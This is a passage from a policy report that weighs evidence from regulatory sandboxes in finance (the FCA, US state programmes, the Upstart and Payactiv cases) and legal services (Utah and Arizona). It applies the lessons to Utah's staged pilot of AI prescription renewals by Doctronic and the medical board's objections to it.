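Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) noted that policymakers promoted the sandbox as good for the economy and the public, while entrepreneurs and investors spoke of it as a route to investment and growth. Most of the evidence concerns investment and growth. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that too little time had passed to evaluate the effects on consumers. For its tenth anniversary, the FCA's innovation service highlighted Cornelli and colleagues' funding results and the fact that eight in ten firms had found its services useful.

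A few tests did measure benefits to customers. HSBC and the start-up Pariti tested an app that used automatic rules to help people save. Its users saved around 20 per cent more than similar customers outside the trial, and the FCA's behavioural economists had helped design the test so that the result would be statistically meaningful. Another firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency at rates 5 to 50 per cent better than the best alternative. However, the FCA selected these examples, and Fahy points out that firms whose tests fail do not have to explain publicly what went wrong.

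The FCA wrote in 2019 that it could not quantify any effect of the sandbox on prices across the market, and that most of the firms it had supported still had few customers. Neither of its evaluations gives the number of test customers who lost money, complained or received compensation. The 2017 report states that every test adhered to the standard safeguards, which shows that firms did what they had agreed to do, but not that the safeguards were enough to protect customers.

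The lack of any well-known disaster is mildly reassuring. The FCA's limits are probably part of the reason, because a small test with guaranteed refunds cannot easily ruin many people. But small tests are also bad at detecting rare harms. If a product seriously harmed one customer in a thousand, a test on 300 people would have about a 74 per cent chance of finding no harm.

Experience in Canada is less reassuring. Allen describes research by Doug Sarro, a law professor, on provincial regulators that used sandboxes to oversee cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to draw public attention to their inaction. They also kept the platforms under specially designed rules long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. Cryptocurrency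 was an unusually volatile business, and sandboxes for other products might have gone better. Still, the regulators tended to miss the unfamiliar risks that a sandbox is supposed to help them spot early.

Allen, a longstanding critic of sandboxes, argues that they give regulators a skewed sample because firms volunteer. Regulators learn nothing about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or those that claim the law does not apply to them. Allen adds that working closely with chosen firms can encourage regulatory capture. The FCA can still find out whether a particular product works, but the selection problem makes it risky to base a rule for a whole industry on a few volunteers.

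### State sandboxes in the United States

Arizona created the first state finance sandbox in 2018 and put its attorney general in charge. A company could test a product on up to 10,000 customers for up to two years without the usual state licence. The limit rose to 17,500 customers if the company showed that it had enough capital and adequate controls. It had to tell customers that the state did not endorse the product. The first participant, a payments company called Omni Mobile, entered that October. Only about ten companies joined in the first two years, and most of the states that copied Arizona appear to have attracted even fewer.

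One likely reason is that a state can offer much less than the FCA. Full FCA authorisation covers the whole country, whereas a company that succeeded in Arizona still needed licences in other states and had to comply with federal law throughout. Many financial start-ups could also partner with an established bank and use its legal powers, which made a small local test less attractive.

Hawaii took a narrower approach and attracted more companies at once. In 2020 it let 12 companies deal in digital currency without the state's money transmitter licence, which had kept many of them out. The sandbox led the state to change its permanent rule, and when the programme closed in 2024, such companies no longer needed the licence. But many of these companies already had customers elsewhere, so Hawaii was not testing an unknown product.

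The state programmes therefore offer little evidence about consumer protection. With so few participants, a clean record could reflect good supervision, low use or luck.

### The Upstart letter

The best-known American test of AI in finance was federal. Upstart, an online lender, relies on machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Besides credit history, its model uses information such as education and employment. The additional information could help people with short credit histories, but it could also lead to indirect discrimination if, for example, the model favoured graduates of colleges that few Black students attend. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics.

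The Bureau's first no-action letter, given to Upstart in September 2017, covered possible violations of that law. In return, Upstart agreed to test its model for discrimination and regularly send the Bureau information about its lending. The Bureau published some results in August 2019. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model would have, and the average annual interest rate on approved loans was 16 per cent lower in relative terms, so a rate of 20 per cent would have fallen to about 16.8 per cent. The gains were similar across the racial and ethnic groups tested and for men and women.

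Upstart produced these figures itself by comparing its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional information and no machine learning, and the Bureau published them. The comparison is useful because it estimates what would have happened to the same applicants under a different method. But the applicants' real alternative might have been another lender with a better model than the hypothetical one. Higher approval rates also help borrowers only if they can repay.

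In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted loan requests to Upstart for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. It found that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart objected that a few invented applicants cannot represent its customers, but agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model. Relman Colfax later reported substantially lower approval rates for Black applicants. This is consistent with the Bureau's figures, because a model can approve more people in every group and still leave a large gap between groups. An evaluation's findings therefore depend on who chooses the question as well as who does the analysis.

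The Bureau gave Upstart a new three-year letter in 2020, but it lasted only until June 2022. Upstart wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model, and the letter required the Bureau to review such changes. When the Bureau said it needed more time, Upstart asked to end the letter so it could make the changes without waiting. Machine-learning companies update their models often, and a regulator that has assessed one version knows less about the next. If a company can leave the programme at will, supervision lasts only as long as the company finds it worthwhile. Upstart could leave because its lending was legal without the letter, but a company that needs a waiver to operate has a much stronger reason to stay and accept the review.

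### How the Bureau's approval of Payactiv ended

Payactiv lets employees draw wages they have already earned before payday. If such an advance counts as a loan, the lender must disclose its cost under the Truth in Lending Act. In December 2020 the Bureau used its own sandbox policy to grant Payactiv a two-year approval, which treated the specified advances as something other than credit. The approval gave Payactiv more protection than a no-action letter would have, because the company could use it as a defence against liability under the Act.

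The Bureau ended the approval in June 2022, about six months early. It had told Payactiv that it was considering this because the company had wrongly suggested in public statements that the Bureau endorsed it or its products. Payactiv then asked for the approval to end so that it could change its fees. The Bureau had decided a narrow legal question about a particular arrangement, but some people could easily have read the company's statements as a general recommendation. British firms had gained credibility in the same way, though usually with the regulator's help.

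In September 2022 the Bureau withdrew its policies on no-action letters and sandbox approvals because it had concluded that they did not do enough to encourage innovation that benefited consumers. In January 2025 it issued new, stricter policies on both. One aim was to avoid giving a single company an advantage over its competitors, a danger that Knight and Mitchell call regulatory privilege in *The Sandbox Paradox*. Between 2019 and 2025 the Bureau expanded, abandoned and revived its programme. Firms that rely on a waiver when they invest in a product risk similar changes in policy wherever the waiver depends on officials' discretion.

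### What carries over to medicine

Several of the FCA's methods would work in medicine with little change. A regulator can limit the number of patients, exclude those at highest risk and require the company to have a plan for ending the test. For prescribing software, the plan would need to identify clinicians who could take over renewals at short notice, so that patients keep getting their drugs if the software is stopped. The delayed confirmation used for automated investment advice also has a close equivalent, in which a clinician checks the software's decision before the pharmacy acts on it. Utah's renewal pilot began with this kind of review.

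The American cases suggest that a company should also need the regulator's agreement before it makes a major change to its model, and should lose its waiver if it advertises the waiver as a safety endorsement. That kind of claim has already appeared in medicine, where Nolla Health has described its Utah agreement as a regulatory authorisation.

Compensation protects customers in finance better than it would protect patients. If a transfer disappears, a refund puts the customer back roughly where they started, and the FCA can make sure in advance that the firm has the money. If a patient with failing kidneys keeps taking a drug that damages them further, a payment may cover dialysis but will not restore the kidneys. Insurance and extra capital are still worth requiring, because an injured patient should not also have to bear the cost. But regulators cannot rely on them as they can in finance,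 where a regulator can let a mistake happen and then have the firm correct it.

Medical harm is also harder to notice than financial harm. Customers usually know when their money has not arrived, and the firm has a record of the transaction. A patient whose drug is no longer suitable may feel fine for months, or may blame the symptoms on the illness the drug is meant to treat. A six-month test with few complaints would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for prescribing software than for a payments app.

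For both reasons, a medical sandbox has to prevent more of the harm before a decision takes effect. But delaying a decision can also be dangerous. An investor who waits two days for an adviser to confirm a recommendation will usually lose little, but a patient who has run out of anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, may have a stroke in that time.

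## Monitoring harm after launch: the record in legal services

Legal clients, like patients, often cannot tell whether the help they received was good. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a sandbox for legal services that aimed to measure harm as it happened. By January 2024 its providers had delivered 76,216 services, and clients had made 14 complaints. The low number of complaints is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and it had little influence on the court's later decisions to shrink the programme.

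### What the court set out to measure

Most US states bar non-lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees. They also forbid the unauthorised practice of law, which is providing legal services without a lawyer's licence. The court's Standing Order No. 15 let providers apply for a waiver of either rule or both. One early use was advice on medical debt, over which creditors bring nearly 22,000 lawsuits a year in Utah. LawNext's *Utah Sandbox OKs Two Programs Enabling Non Lawyers to Give Legal Advice* (2021) reports that in 2021 the sandbox admitted two programmes in which non-lawyers would give such advice.

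The order also created the Office of Legal Services Innovation (the innovation office), which runs the sandbox and is separate from the Utah AI office. A volunteer committee reviews each application, and the court makes the final decision.

The court wanted the innovation office to regulate by evidence. As Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel explain in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox, Part 2* (2025), the office was to compare the risks of a service with those of the legal help that people could otherwise get, and to set "probabilistic thresholds for acceptable levels of harm". It tracks three harms:

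- A client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result.
- A client fails to exercise legal rights through ignorance or bad advice.
- A client buys an unnecessary or inappropriate legal service.

The court adapted this list from a 2019 proposal by IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that now evaluates the sandbox. In the IAALS version, a result counted as bad if it was worse than what the client would have got from the next best alternative. Utah dropped that comparison. Utah's wording is easier to apply to a single case, but a count of inaccurate results cannot show whether clients were better off than they would have been without the sandbox. Utah also left out two harms on the IAALS list, paying too much and never seeking legal help.

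### Closer supervision for riskier services

The innovation office sorts providers into levels by how much a lawyer is involved, on the assumption that less involvement means more risk.

| Level | Who does the legal work | Reports to the office | Audit of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers, in a business that non-lawyers own or share fees with | Every three months | Not required |
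| Moderate | Non-lawyers or software, with a Utah lawyer overseeing the service | Monthly | If the court asks for one |
| High | Non-lawyers or software, with little or no involvement by a lawyer | Monthly | After 20 to 30 completed cases |

At launch, officials used four levels of risk. They later merged two of them and renamed the scale levels of "innovation", because "risk" sounded negative. A client who learns that a service is highly innovative is unlikely to realize that the label refers to risk.

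When the sandbox opened, software that completed legal documents with a lawyer's involvement counted as low risk. Other legal software counted as moderate risk if a lawyer was involved and high risk if not. At the moderate level, a Utah lawyer must oversee the service's design and regularly review its quality, but need not approve each piece of work before a client relies on it. The medical equivalent would be a doctor who checks some of the software's prescription renewals after patients have received their drugs.

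For every service, providers must report what the client wanted, received and paid, along with the legal outcome and any complaint. In an audit, the provider gathers 20 files and removes details that identify clients. Two Utah lawyers who know that area of law then assess the work independently. The provider pays $2,000 for the audit.

When a client complains, the office decides whether one of the three harms is probable. If it is, the office asks the provider to explain and gives it a chance to fix the problem. A provider that fails to do so can be suspended or removed. These steps depend on whether problems are "minor", "moderate" or "severe", rather than on the numerical thresholds the court had asked for.

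### What the monitoring found

By the end of June 2022 the office had received 11 complaints, or one for every 2,123 services, according to a Stanford Law School study published that year. Six of them, or one for every 3,892 services, concerned possible harm from the legal service itself. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) took the figures as a sign that "being a lawyer isn't the magic bullet protecting the public". LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) made the stronger claim of "no harm to consumers" in its headline, which six complaints about possible harm did not justify.

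*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox, Part 3* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) has the most recent detailed count, which runs to January 2024. There had been 14 complaints by then, nine of which concerned one of the three harms. That is one complaint for every 5,444 services and one harm-related complaint for every 8,468. However, the evaluation gives the overall rate as one in 4,011, which would mean 19 complaints. It also puts complaints at less than 0.01 per cent of services, when 14 complaints would be about 0.018 per cent. The rate is very low on any of these figures, but the mistakes are a problem in a report that has so little other evidence on quality.

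The complaint rate also looks lower per service than per person. By July 2023, about 24,000 people had received 60,798 services, or roughly 2.5 each. If that ratio held, the sandbox had served about 30,000 people by January 2024, and one in 3,300 had made a harm-related complaint.

The rate of harm-related complaints also fell surprisingly fast. The first six arose from about 23,400 services, or one in every 3,900, and the next three from about 52,900, or one in every 17,600. The services may have become more than four times safer in a year and a half, but it seems at least as likely that fewer dissatisfied clients complained or that the mix of work changed, since business, military and immigration services had overtaken wills and family cases.

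About four-fifths of the services in this record came from lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved. The published complaint rates combine all types of provider, so problems with software or non-lawyers could easily go unnoticed.

The high-risk level produced no record because the only provider the court authorised at that level withdrew without launching. Utah therefore learned nothing about how legal software performs when no lawyer oversees it, although that is the part of the sandbox closest to fully autonomous prescribing. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that the programme had not attracted the kinds of technology regulators had perhaps hoped for.

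The evidence on compliance is also limited. By January 2024, 33 of the 51 authorised providers had sent in data. Cornett and colleagues found that nearly every provider that had launched had filed at least one report, but many of them had to report monthly, so a single report is weak evidence of compliance. Some providers called the requirements unclear or inconsistent, and one said that reporting was the hardest part of participating.

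IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* describes the institute as an independent third-party evaluator, but it also says the sandbox is built largely on the institute's model. Lucy Ricca, who co-wrote that model, became the innovation office's first executive director and later co-wrote both of Stanford's studies. She still had a role at the office when the 2022 study appeared, according to an editor's note to an article by Ricca and Ambrose. People close to the sandbox's design therefore produced most of the evidence that it is safe, though that does not make the figures wrong, and the institute's reports contain plenty of criticism.

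### Why clients seldom complain

Before complaining, a client must notice that something went wrong, connect it to the legal service and decide that a complaint is worth the trouble. Each step is difficult with legal work. Wills and other end-of-life planning made up the largest share of services in 15 of the first 18 months with data. If a will lacks the required witnesses, people may discover the mistake only after the client has died.

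The harms on Utah's list are particularly hard for clients to detect. People who don't know they have a right won't notice that they failed to exercise it. A tenant who never hears of a defence against eviction may lose the case and blame the landlord or the judge. A person who buys an unnecessary service usually believes it is necessary because of advice from an expert or a convincing program.

Clients also gain little by complaining. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* warns that the office does not help to resolve complaints and may share them with the provider. Clients who want a refund or a corrected document therefore have less reason to fill in the form, although a regulator can reasonably decide not to mediate.

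Critics told the court that waiting for complaints was too passive. In March 2023 it responded by requiring providers to survey every client. At a minimum, providers must ask how likely the client is to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how the client benefited from it. Neither question covers whether anything went wrong, and a client who is happy with a will may not know it is invalid. That same month, the court admitted that it had "very little data" on whether the reforms were benefiting consumers.

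Low complaint numbers do not prove that the services were bad, either. Five of the first 11 complaints did not concern the quality of legal work, and some of the others may have been unfounded. Cornett and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data on ordinary lawyers. The court had promised to judge the sandbox against the existing alternatives, but it had no figures for that comparison.

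Many clients would not have gone to a lawyer anyway. In a national survey that IAALS helped to produce, people took even their most serious legal problem to a lawyer only about 23 per cent of the time. A service that makes occasional mistakes could still leave most of its clients better off than they would be on their own. Supporters of prescribing software make a similar argument about patients who would otherwise go without a renewal. To test this argument, a regulator has to find out what happened to people who did not use the service.

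### How far audits correct the count

Audits can catch mistakes that clients miss, because experienced lawyers read the work itself. Auditors had completed only three audits by January 2024, all of moderate-risk providers. They found no material or substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. If each audit covered the standard 20 files, the auditors read 60 files, or about one for every 730 of the 43,900 services that moderate-risk providers had delivered.

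The way the office chooses work for audit weakens the check further. At the moderate level, the court may order an audit when clients complain, so providers whose clients notice nothing may never face one. Providers also gather their own files, so they can leave out their worst work unless someone else selects the files at random.

Reviewing even a fair selection of files would miss some harm. A file shows the advice a client received, but often not whether the client followed it or what happened afterward. It may also omit an important fact because nobody asked about it. A doctor reviewing a chatbot's prescription renewals has the same problem, because the record will look sound even if the chatbot never asked about a new symptom.

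Outcome data could have filled part of this gap. Providers had to report the legal outcome of each service, but Cornett and colleagues list no outcomes among the data they took from the office's published reports. Utah's courts hold records of debt and eviction cases in which people had no help. Comparing those cases with similar ones from the sandbox would have provided much better evidence about harm than 14 complaints, although people who seek help may differ from those who don't.

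### Whether the benefits exceeded the cost

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox, Part 4* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2026) estimates that the sandbox produced $1.17 to $1.71 in social value for every dollar invested in its first three years. It puts the cost at $1.3 million to $1.5 million, mostly for running the innovation office, and the benefits at $1.5 million to $2.6 million.

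The largest estimated benefit is the $960,000 to $1.2 million that clients saved on lawyers. The researchers assumed that 18 to 20 per cent of services each replaced one hour of a lawyer's work. A Utah lawyer charged about $250 to $260 an hour, and the average sandbox service cost $162. One hour is probably a cautious guess for many services.

The other benefits are less well supported. The estimate includes $204,000 to $682,000 for the time judges and court staff would typically spend on the kinds of cases the sandbox might affect. The researchers state that this part of the calculation "does not estimate actual cost savings to the courts", but they count the full amount as a benefit. Without it, the return falls to between $1.01 and $1.26 on the dollar. They also credit the sandbox with saving some clients $46 to $92 each in missed work, childcare and similar costs, based on an assumed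 fraction of household income. Without either benefit, the return is about 77 cents on the dollar.

The calculation does not deduct harm to clients or what providers spent on their own services. It also omits what may be the sandbox's main benefit: some people solved legal problems they would otherwise have ignored or failed to solve. The researchers reasonably add that new programmes cost most at the start. The true return could be well above or below their range, so the estimate is weak support for either keeping or closing the sandbox.

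### Arizona's permanent licences

Arizona began its reform in 2020 without a sandbox. Its Supreme Court decided that the ban on non-lawyers owning law firms was an economic restriction, not an ethical rule, and repealed it. Firms wholly or partly owned by non-lawyers can now apply for a licence as an alternative business structure. Arizona treats them much like other law firms and does not limit the areas of law they practise. The reform let non-lawyers own and profit from firms, but unlike Utah's, it did not let those firms use non-lawyers or software to practise law.

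The Arizona and Utah programmes looked fairly similar at first. LawNext reported that in 2022, 84 per cent of approved providers across the two states said they served consumers and small businesses, and 61 per cent described some technological innovation. Arizona's programme has since grown from 19 licensed firms in 2022 to 136 by 30 April 2025, while Utah's has shrunk from 39 providers to 11, according to Stanford Law School.

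Permanence is probably part of the reason. An investor in an Arizona firm can expect its licence to outlast the experiment, while providers told IAALS that uncertainty about their long-term status in Utah made them hesitate. Utah also tightened its entry criteria, so the numbers reflect more than which model firms prefer.

Complaint counts are weak evidence of which state's model is safer. The 2022 study found no reported complaints against Arizona's new firms and 11 in Utah, but Utah required providers to report complaints to the regulator along with their other data, which usually brings more of them to light. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) concluded that consumer harm remained minimal in both states and that lawyers were still central to the work. Because lawyers kept that role, Arizona is a weak guide to what happens when software replaces a licensed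 professional.

Arizona's growth has also raised concerns because private equity investors and companies that finance lawsuits own a growing share of the new firms, and many firms concentrate on personal injury and mass claims. Critics point to private equity's effects on the quality of health care. The reform may also do less for people with little money. Only Utah's sandbox contained non-profit providers focused on low-income clients, which suggests that letting non-lawyers do legal work matters more to those clients than letting them own firms.

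### How Utah's sandbox shrank

The court originally planned a two-year pilot. In May 2021, after nine months, it extended the sandbox to seven years, until the end of August 2027, because it wanted more time to see what the reforms did. That was sensible given how little it knew. Providers had delivered only 612 services by that February, too few for good results to have been the main reason for the extension.

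Later changes had more to do with money and pressure from lawyers. Early funding came largely from charitable grants, the courts and federal pandemic relief, and the innovation office cost about $384,000 a year to run. In March 2023 the court moved the office under the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' professional association, which had to pay for a full-time director. The court kept the final say over who could enter, introduced fees and background checks, and opened the committee's meetings to the public. In its letter announcing the changes, the court responded to feedback that came mostly from the bar, whose members could lose business to some of the providers. Sandbox leaders told Cornett and colleagues that resistance within the profession had helped shape the rules, and some thought the changes had been rushed and reactive.

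The same letter required new applicants to show that they would reach people underserved by the legal market. By then the office had stopped taking applications, and it did not resume until after September 2024. That month the court narrowed the requirement to underserved people in Utah and applied it to existing providers, so providers that did not qualify had to leave. The court also barred for-profit companies from offering immigration services, which had been the second most common kind of work in the sandbox.

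Evidence played some part in these decisions. The court complained that low-risk providers, which made up 37 of the 51 providers in January 2024, were using a disproportionate amount of the office's time. Regulators also limited which clients providers could serve because they had seen how heavily Arizona's firms concentrated on personal injury. But this evidence concerned staff time and the type of work firms chose. The complaints and audits did not show that clients of the excluded providers had suffered more harm than other clients, and the published data could not have shown whether they had.

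In early 2025 the court replaced an annual fee of $250 plus 0.5 per cent of sandbox revenue with a flat $5,000. This raised the fee for providers earning less than $950,000 a year from their sandbox services, the ones least able to afford it. An undated feedback form from the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation lists only seven providers, including a university institute and a non-profit that trains community advocates.

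The public record shrank as well. The office published its last full monthly report in January 2024 and removed the whole archive from its website about a year later, without giving a reason. It has since resumed posting a few monthly figures but has not restored the old reports. When a provider leaves, the office also takes down the documents describing what the court had allowed that provider to do. Another state that wanted to learn from Utah's failures would now struggle to find records of them.

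The court has not yet decided what will replace the sandbox. In March 2025 Justice Diana Hagen proposed a committee to evaluate it, and the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform (2026) said in an interim report the following February that it planned to deliver final recommendations later in the year. Its group on AI has met staff from the Utah AI office. The committee's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that in April the group debated whether its proposals should become a formal rule, which would require public comment, or a standing order, which the court could amend quickly as the technology changed. A committee agenda shows that the group was still discussing a draft in September. The remaining providers can earn an annual licence with lighter reporting duties, but it is valid only while the pilot lasts. Unless the court creates a permanent licence before the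 end of August 2027, even providers with a clean record will have no lawful way to continue the work that needed a waiver.

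## Handing decisions to the AI in stages: Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's legal sandbox never tested software that worked without a lawyer. The state's prescribing pilots are designed to move gradually toward letting AI make decisions without a doctor's prior approval. Doctors approve each decision at first, then check decisions after patients have received their drugs, and finally review only a sample. Doctronic signed the first of these agreements in October 2025, and a year later doctors were still approving every renewal. By then Utah had approved four more health pilots.

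### From request to pharmacy

A patient starts on Doctronic's website by confirming that they are in Utah, naming the drug and choosing a pharmacy in the state. They then upload an identity document and a selfie and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to tell patients, before the software discusses the prescription, that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. Under the contract, an outside company also verifies the patient's identity, partly so that nobody can collect extra renewals through several accounts.

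The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it can't do this, it tells the patient it is unable to help and gives an email address for technical support. Otherwise, Doctronic checks the patient's dispensing history through Surescripts, a network that collects prescription records. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-founder, said its database connects to about 95 per cent of pharmacies. If the history shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

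The AI then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests, and checks the patient's other medicines and supplements for dangerous interactions. Finally, it compares the answers with clinical guidelines.

If the AI approves the request, it authorises a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, and the pharmacist sees that an AI system generated the renewal. A physician decides if the case is complicated, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to one. The software may not change a dose or start a new drug. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, but the contract does not specify how many.

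Most of the AI's information about a patient's current health comes from the patient. Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, while Doctronic's system cannot. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, warned that patients may deliberately or accidentally leave out part of their medical history. A doctor on the telephone also depends on the patient's answers, but a patient's regular doctor usually has a chart to check them against.

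### The formulary

Doctronic's original formulary listed 192 drugs. Many are fairly low-risk, such as vitamins, allergy tablets and heartburn treatments. Others treat common long-term conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A few can cause serious harm if the patient's health has changed. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause severe bleeding, and flecainide, which corrects an abnormal heart rhythm, can trigger a dangerous one in some people with heart disease.

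The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 2026 memorandum describes the formulary as a list of maintenance medications that excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The list also includes drugs that are not maintenance treatments, such as cough medicines and ketorolac, a painkiller whose tablets patients should take for no more than five days. Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, but the list puts it under drugs for inflammation and pain, not under those for the eyes.

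Doctors and pharmacists reviewed the formulary before launch, and the state removed several riskier drugs on their advice. It has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines, leaving 190 drugs.

### The three phases

Under the contract signed in October 2025, phase one covers Doctronic's first 250 patients. A physician licensed in Utah reviews every decision before the prescription reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals to pharmacies itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter.

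Press accounts differ on these numbers. Healthesystems reported the contract's figures, but Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now* described a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random sampling of about 10 per cent. It omits the phase in which doctors review every case afterwards.

Accounts of the first threshold differ partly because the state changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The FAQ mentions no change to the later phases, so the contract's sampling rate of 5 to 10 per cent appears to still apply.

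Counting by group is better than the original rule, under which Doctronic could have qualified to renew blood thinners without prior review after 250 patients had mostly renewed allergy tablets and statins. If the state's groups match the formulary's nine drug classes, doctors will approve at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances. But a group can include very different drugs. Doctors could see hundreds of renewals for common blood pressure tablets and hardly any for a less common heart failure drug, yet both would advance together.

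For phase one, the contract requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It sets no minimum for any of these measures, so officials have considerable discretion in deciding when the AI is ready.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it was too early for firm conclusions. An outside test had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. Tanner reported that the pilot was still in phase one in early November 2026.

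By then its original term had ended. The contract runs for 12 months from signing, so the waiver was due to expire in late October 2026 unless the office extended it. In late November, the office's FAQ still listed October as the end date and said that continuing would require a decision, but it didn't record one. Tanner's account of an active pilot suggests that the office extended the waiver or at least allowed the pilot to continue. The office should publish that decision, because Doctronic's protection from the licensing rules depends on it.

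### The medical board's objections

The service went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the sandbox, said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the pilot reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". That principle describes phase one fairly well but is hard to apply to phase three.

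The state did not consult the medical board before the launch, and the board learned of the agreement only after the system was available to patients. In its April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) dated the agreement to 6 January, more than two months after the parties had signed it. Yet Doctronic had promised in its proposal, which is part of the contract, to share performance results with the board, and had presented the pilot as a chance for board members to learn from the technology and develop policy.

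Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, discussed the pilot with the board in March. On 20 April, 11 board members asked the state to suspend it immediately pending further discussion. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug is still working. Without that assessment, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

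The Utah Department of Commerce published its refusal the next day. It argued mainly that the pilot met the ordinary standard of care because physicians were already reviewing every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. Officials invited the board to examine the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and recommend specialists. They also criticised the board's members for writing their letter outside a public meeting.

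The state had a reasonable case for continuing phase one, because a suspension would have stopped doctors from checking renewals they were competent to check. But phase one's safeguards could not address the board's concern about later phases, when patients would receive drugs before a doctor had reviewed the request.

The two sides also described ordinary renewals differently. The board described a careful reassessment. In a memorandum two weeks later, the AI office said that a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests, though it acknowledged that precise national data on this were limited. If the board is right about the typical renewal, removing the doctor takes away an important safeguard, but if the office is right, the AI's interview may be more thorough than the care it replaces.

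Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board's request in a letter of 13 May. The board voted unanimously to ratify its own letter at a public meeting on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Both of the board's public members, neither of whom had signed the letter, took part in the vote. The board also voted to meet the AI office to discuss how to regulate the pilots safely.

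At that meeting on 18 June, representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance treated AI as a tool to assist clinicians and did not cover autonomous use. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had started with how to use AI instead of whether to use it. Members considered a working group and officials asked who wanted to join, but the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that session record no vote.

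The board later established a working group, which meets with the AI office regularly and comments on proposals before approval, according to the office's FAQ. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a State of Utah presentation to the board, proposed that such a group review each system's scope, competence and supervision and make recommendations to the board. The working group gives doctors a chance to object before patients are involved, which they did not have with Doctronic. The AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing still make the final decision.

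### How much the AI should know about a patient

Critics of the pilot objected that Doctronic could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's medical records. In its memorandum of 6 May, the AI office considered whether to require them. A dispensing history shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full electronic record may also show declining kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug that still appears active in the pharmacy's records.

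The office considered three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's records from another provider or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment with a clinician affiliated with Doctronic.
- **Option B:** Doctronic would recommend sharing records or having the appointment on the patient's first or second visit, but could still renew the prescription if the patient declined and gave a reason.
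- **Option C:** The pilot would continue without a new requirement.

The office chose Option B. It worried that Option A would restrict access for people without a regular doctor, who made up 22.1 per cent of Utah adults in one estimate. But Option A would have offered those people a free appointment. That would have made renewals slower and more expensive to provide, but it would have excluded only patients who would not or could not attend.

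The office also argued that requiring records would add only modest protection because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which records mattered most. This is the weakest part of its case, because later in the same memorandum the office proposed requiring current laboratory results for several drugs on the formulary.

Its comparison with other services is stronger. Telehealth clinicians often renew prescriptions for unfamiliar patients without seeing their earlier records, and pharmacists can use dispensing histories to supply emergency refills. A strict rule for Doctronic would hold it to a higher standard than some of its human competitors. Still, the office acknowledged that past records are most useful in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

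Another advantage of Option B is that it shows why patients do not share records, whether because of privacy, technical problems or the lack of a previous doctor. But the patients who decline may be the ones whose records contain important unexpected information. To find out whether missing records cause harm, the state would need to record these patients' reasons and follow them after their renewals.

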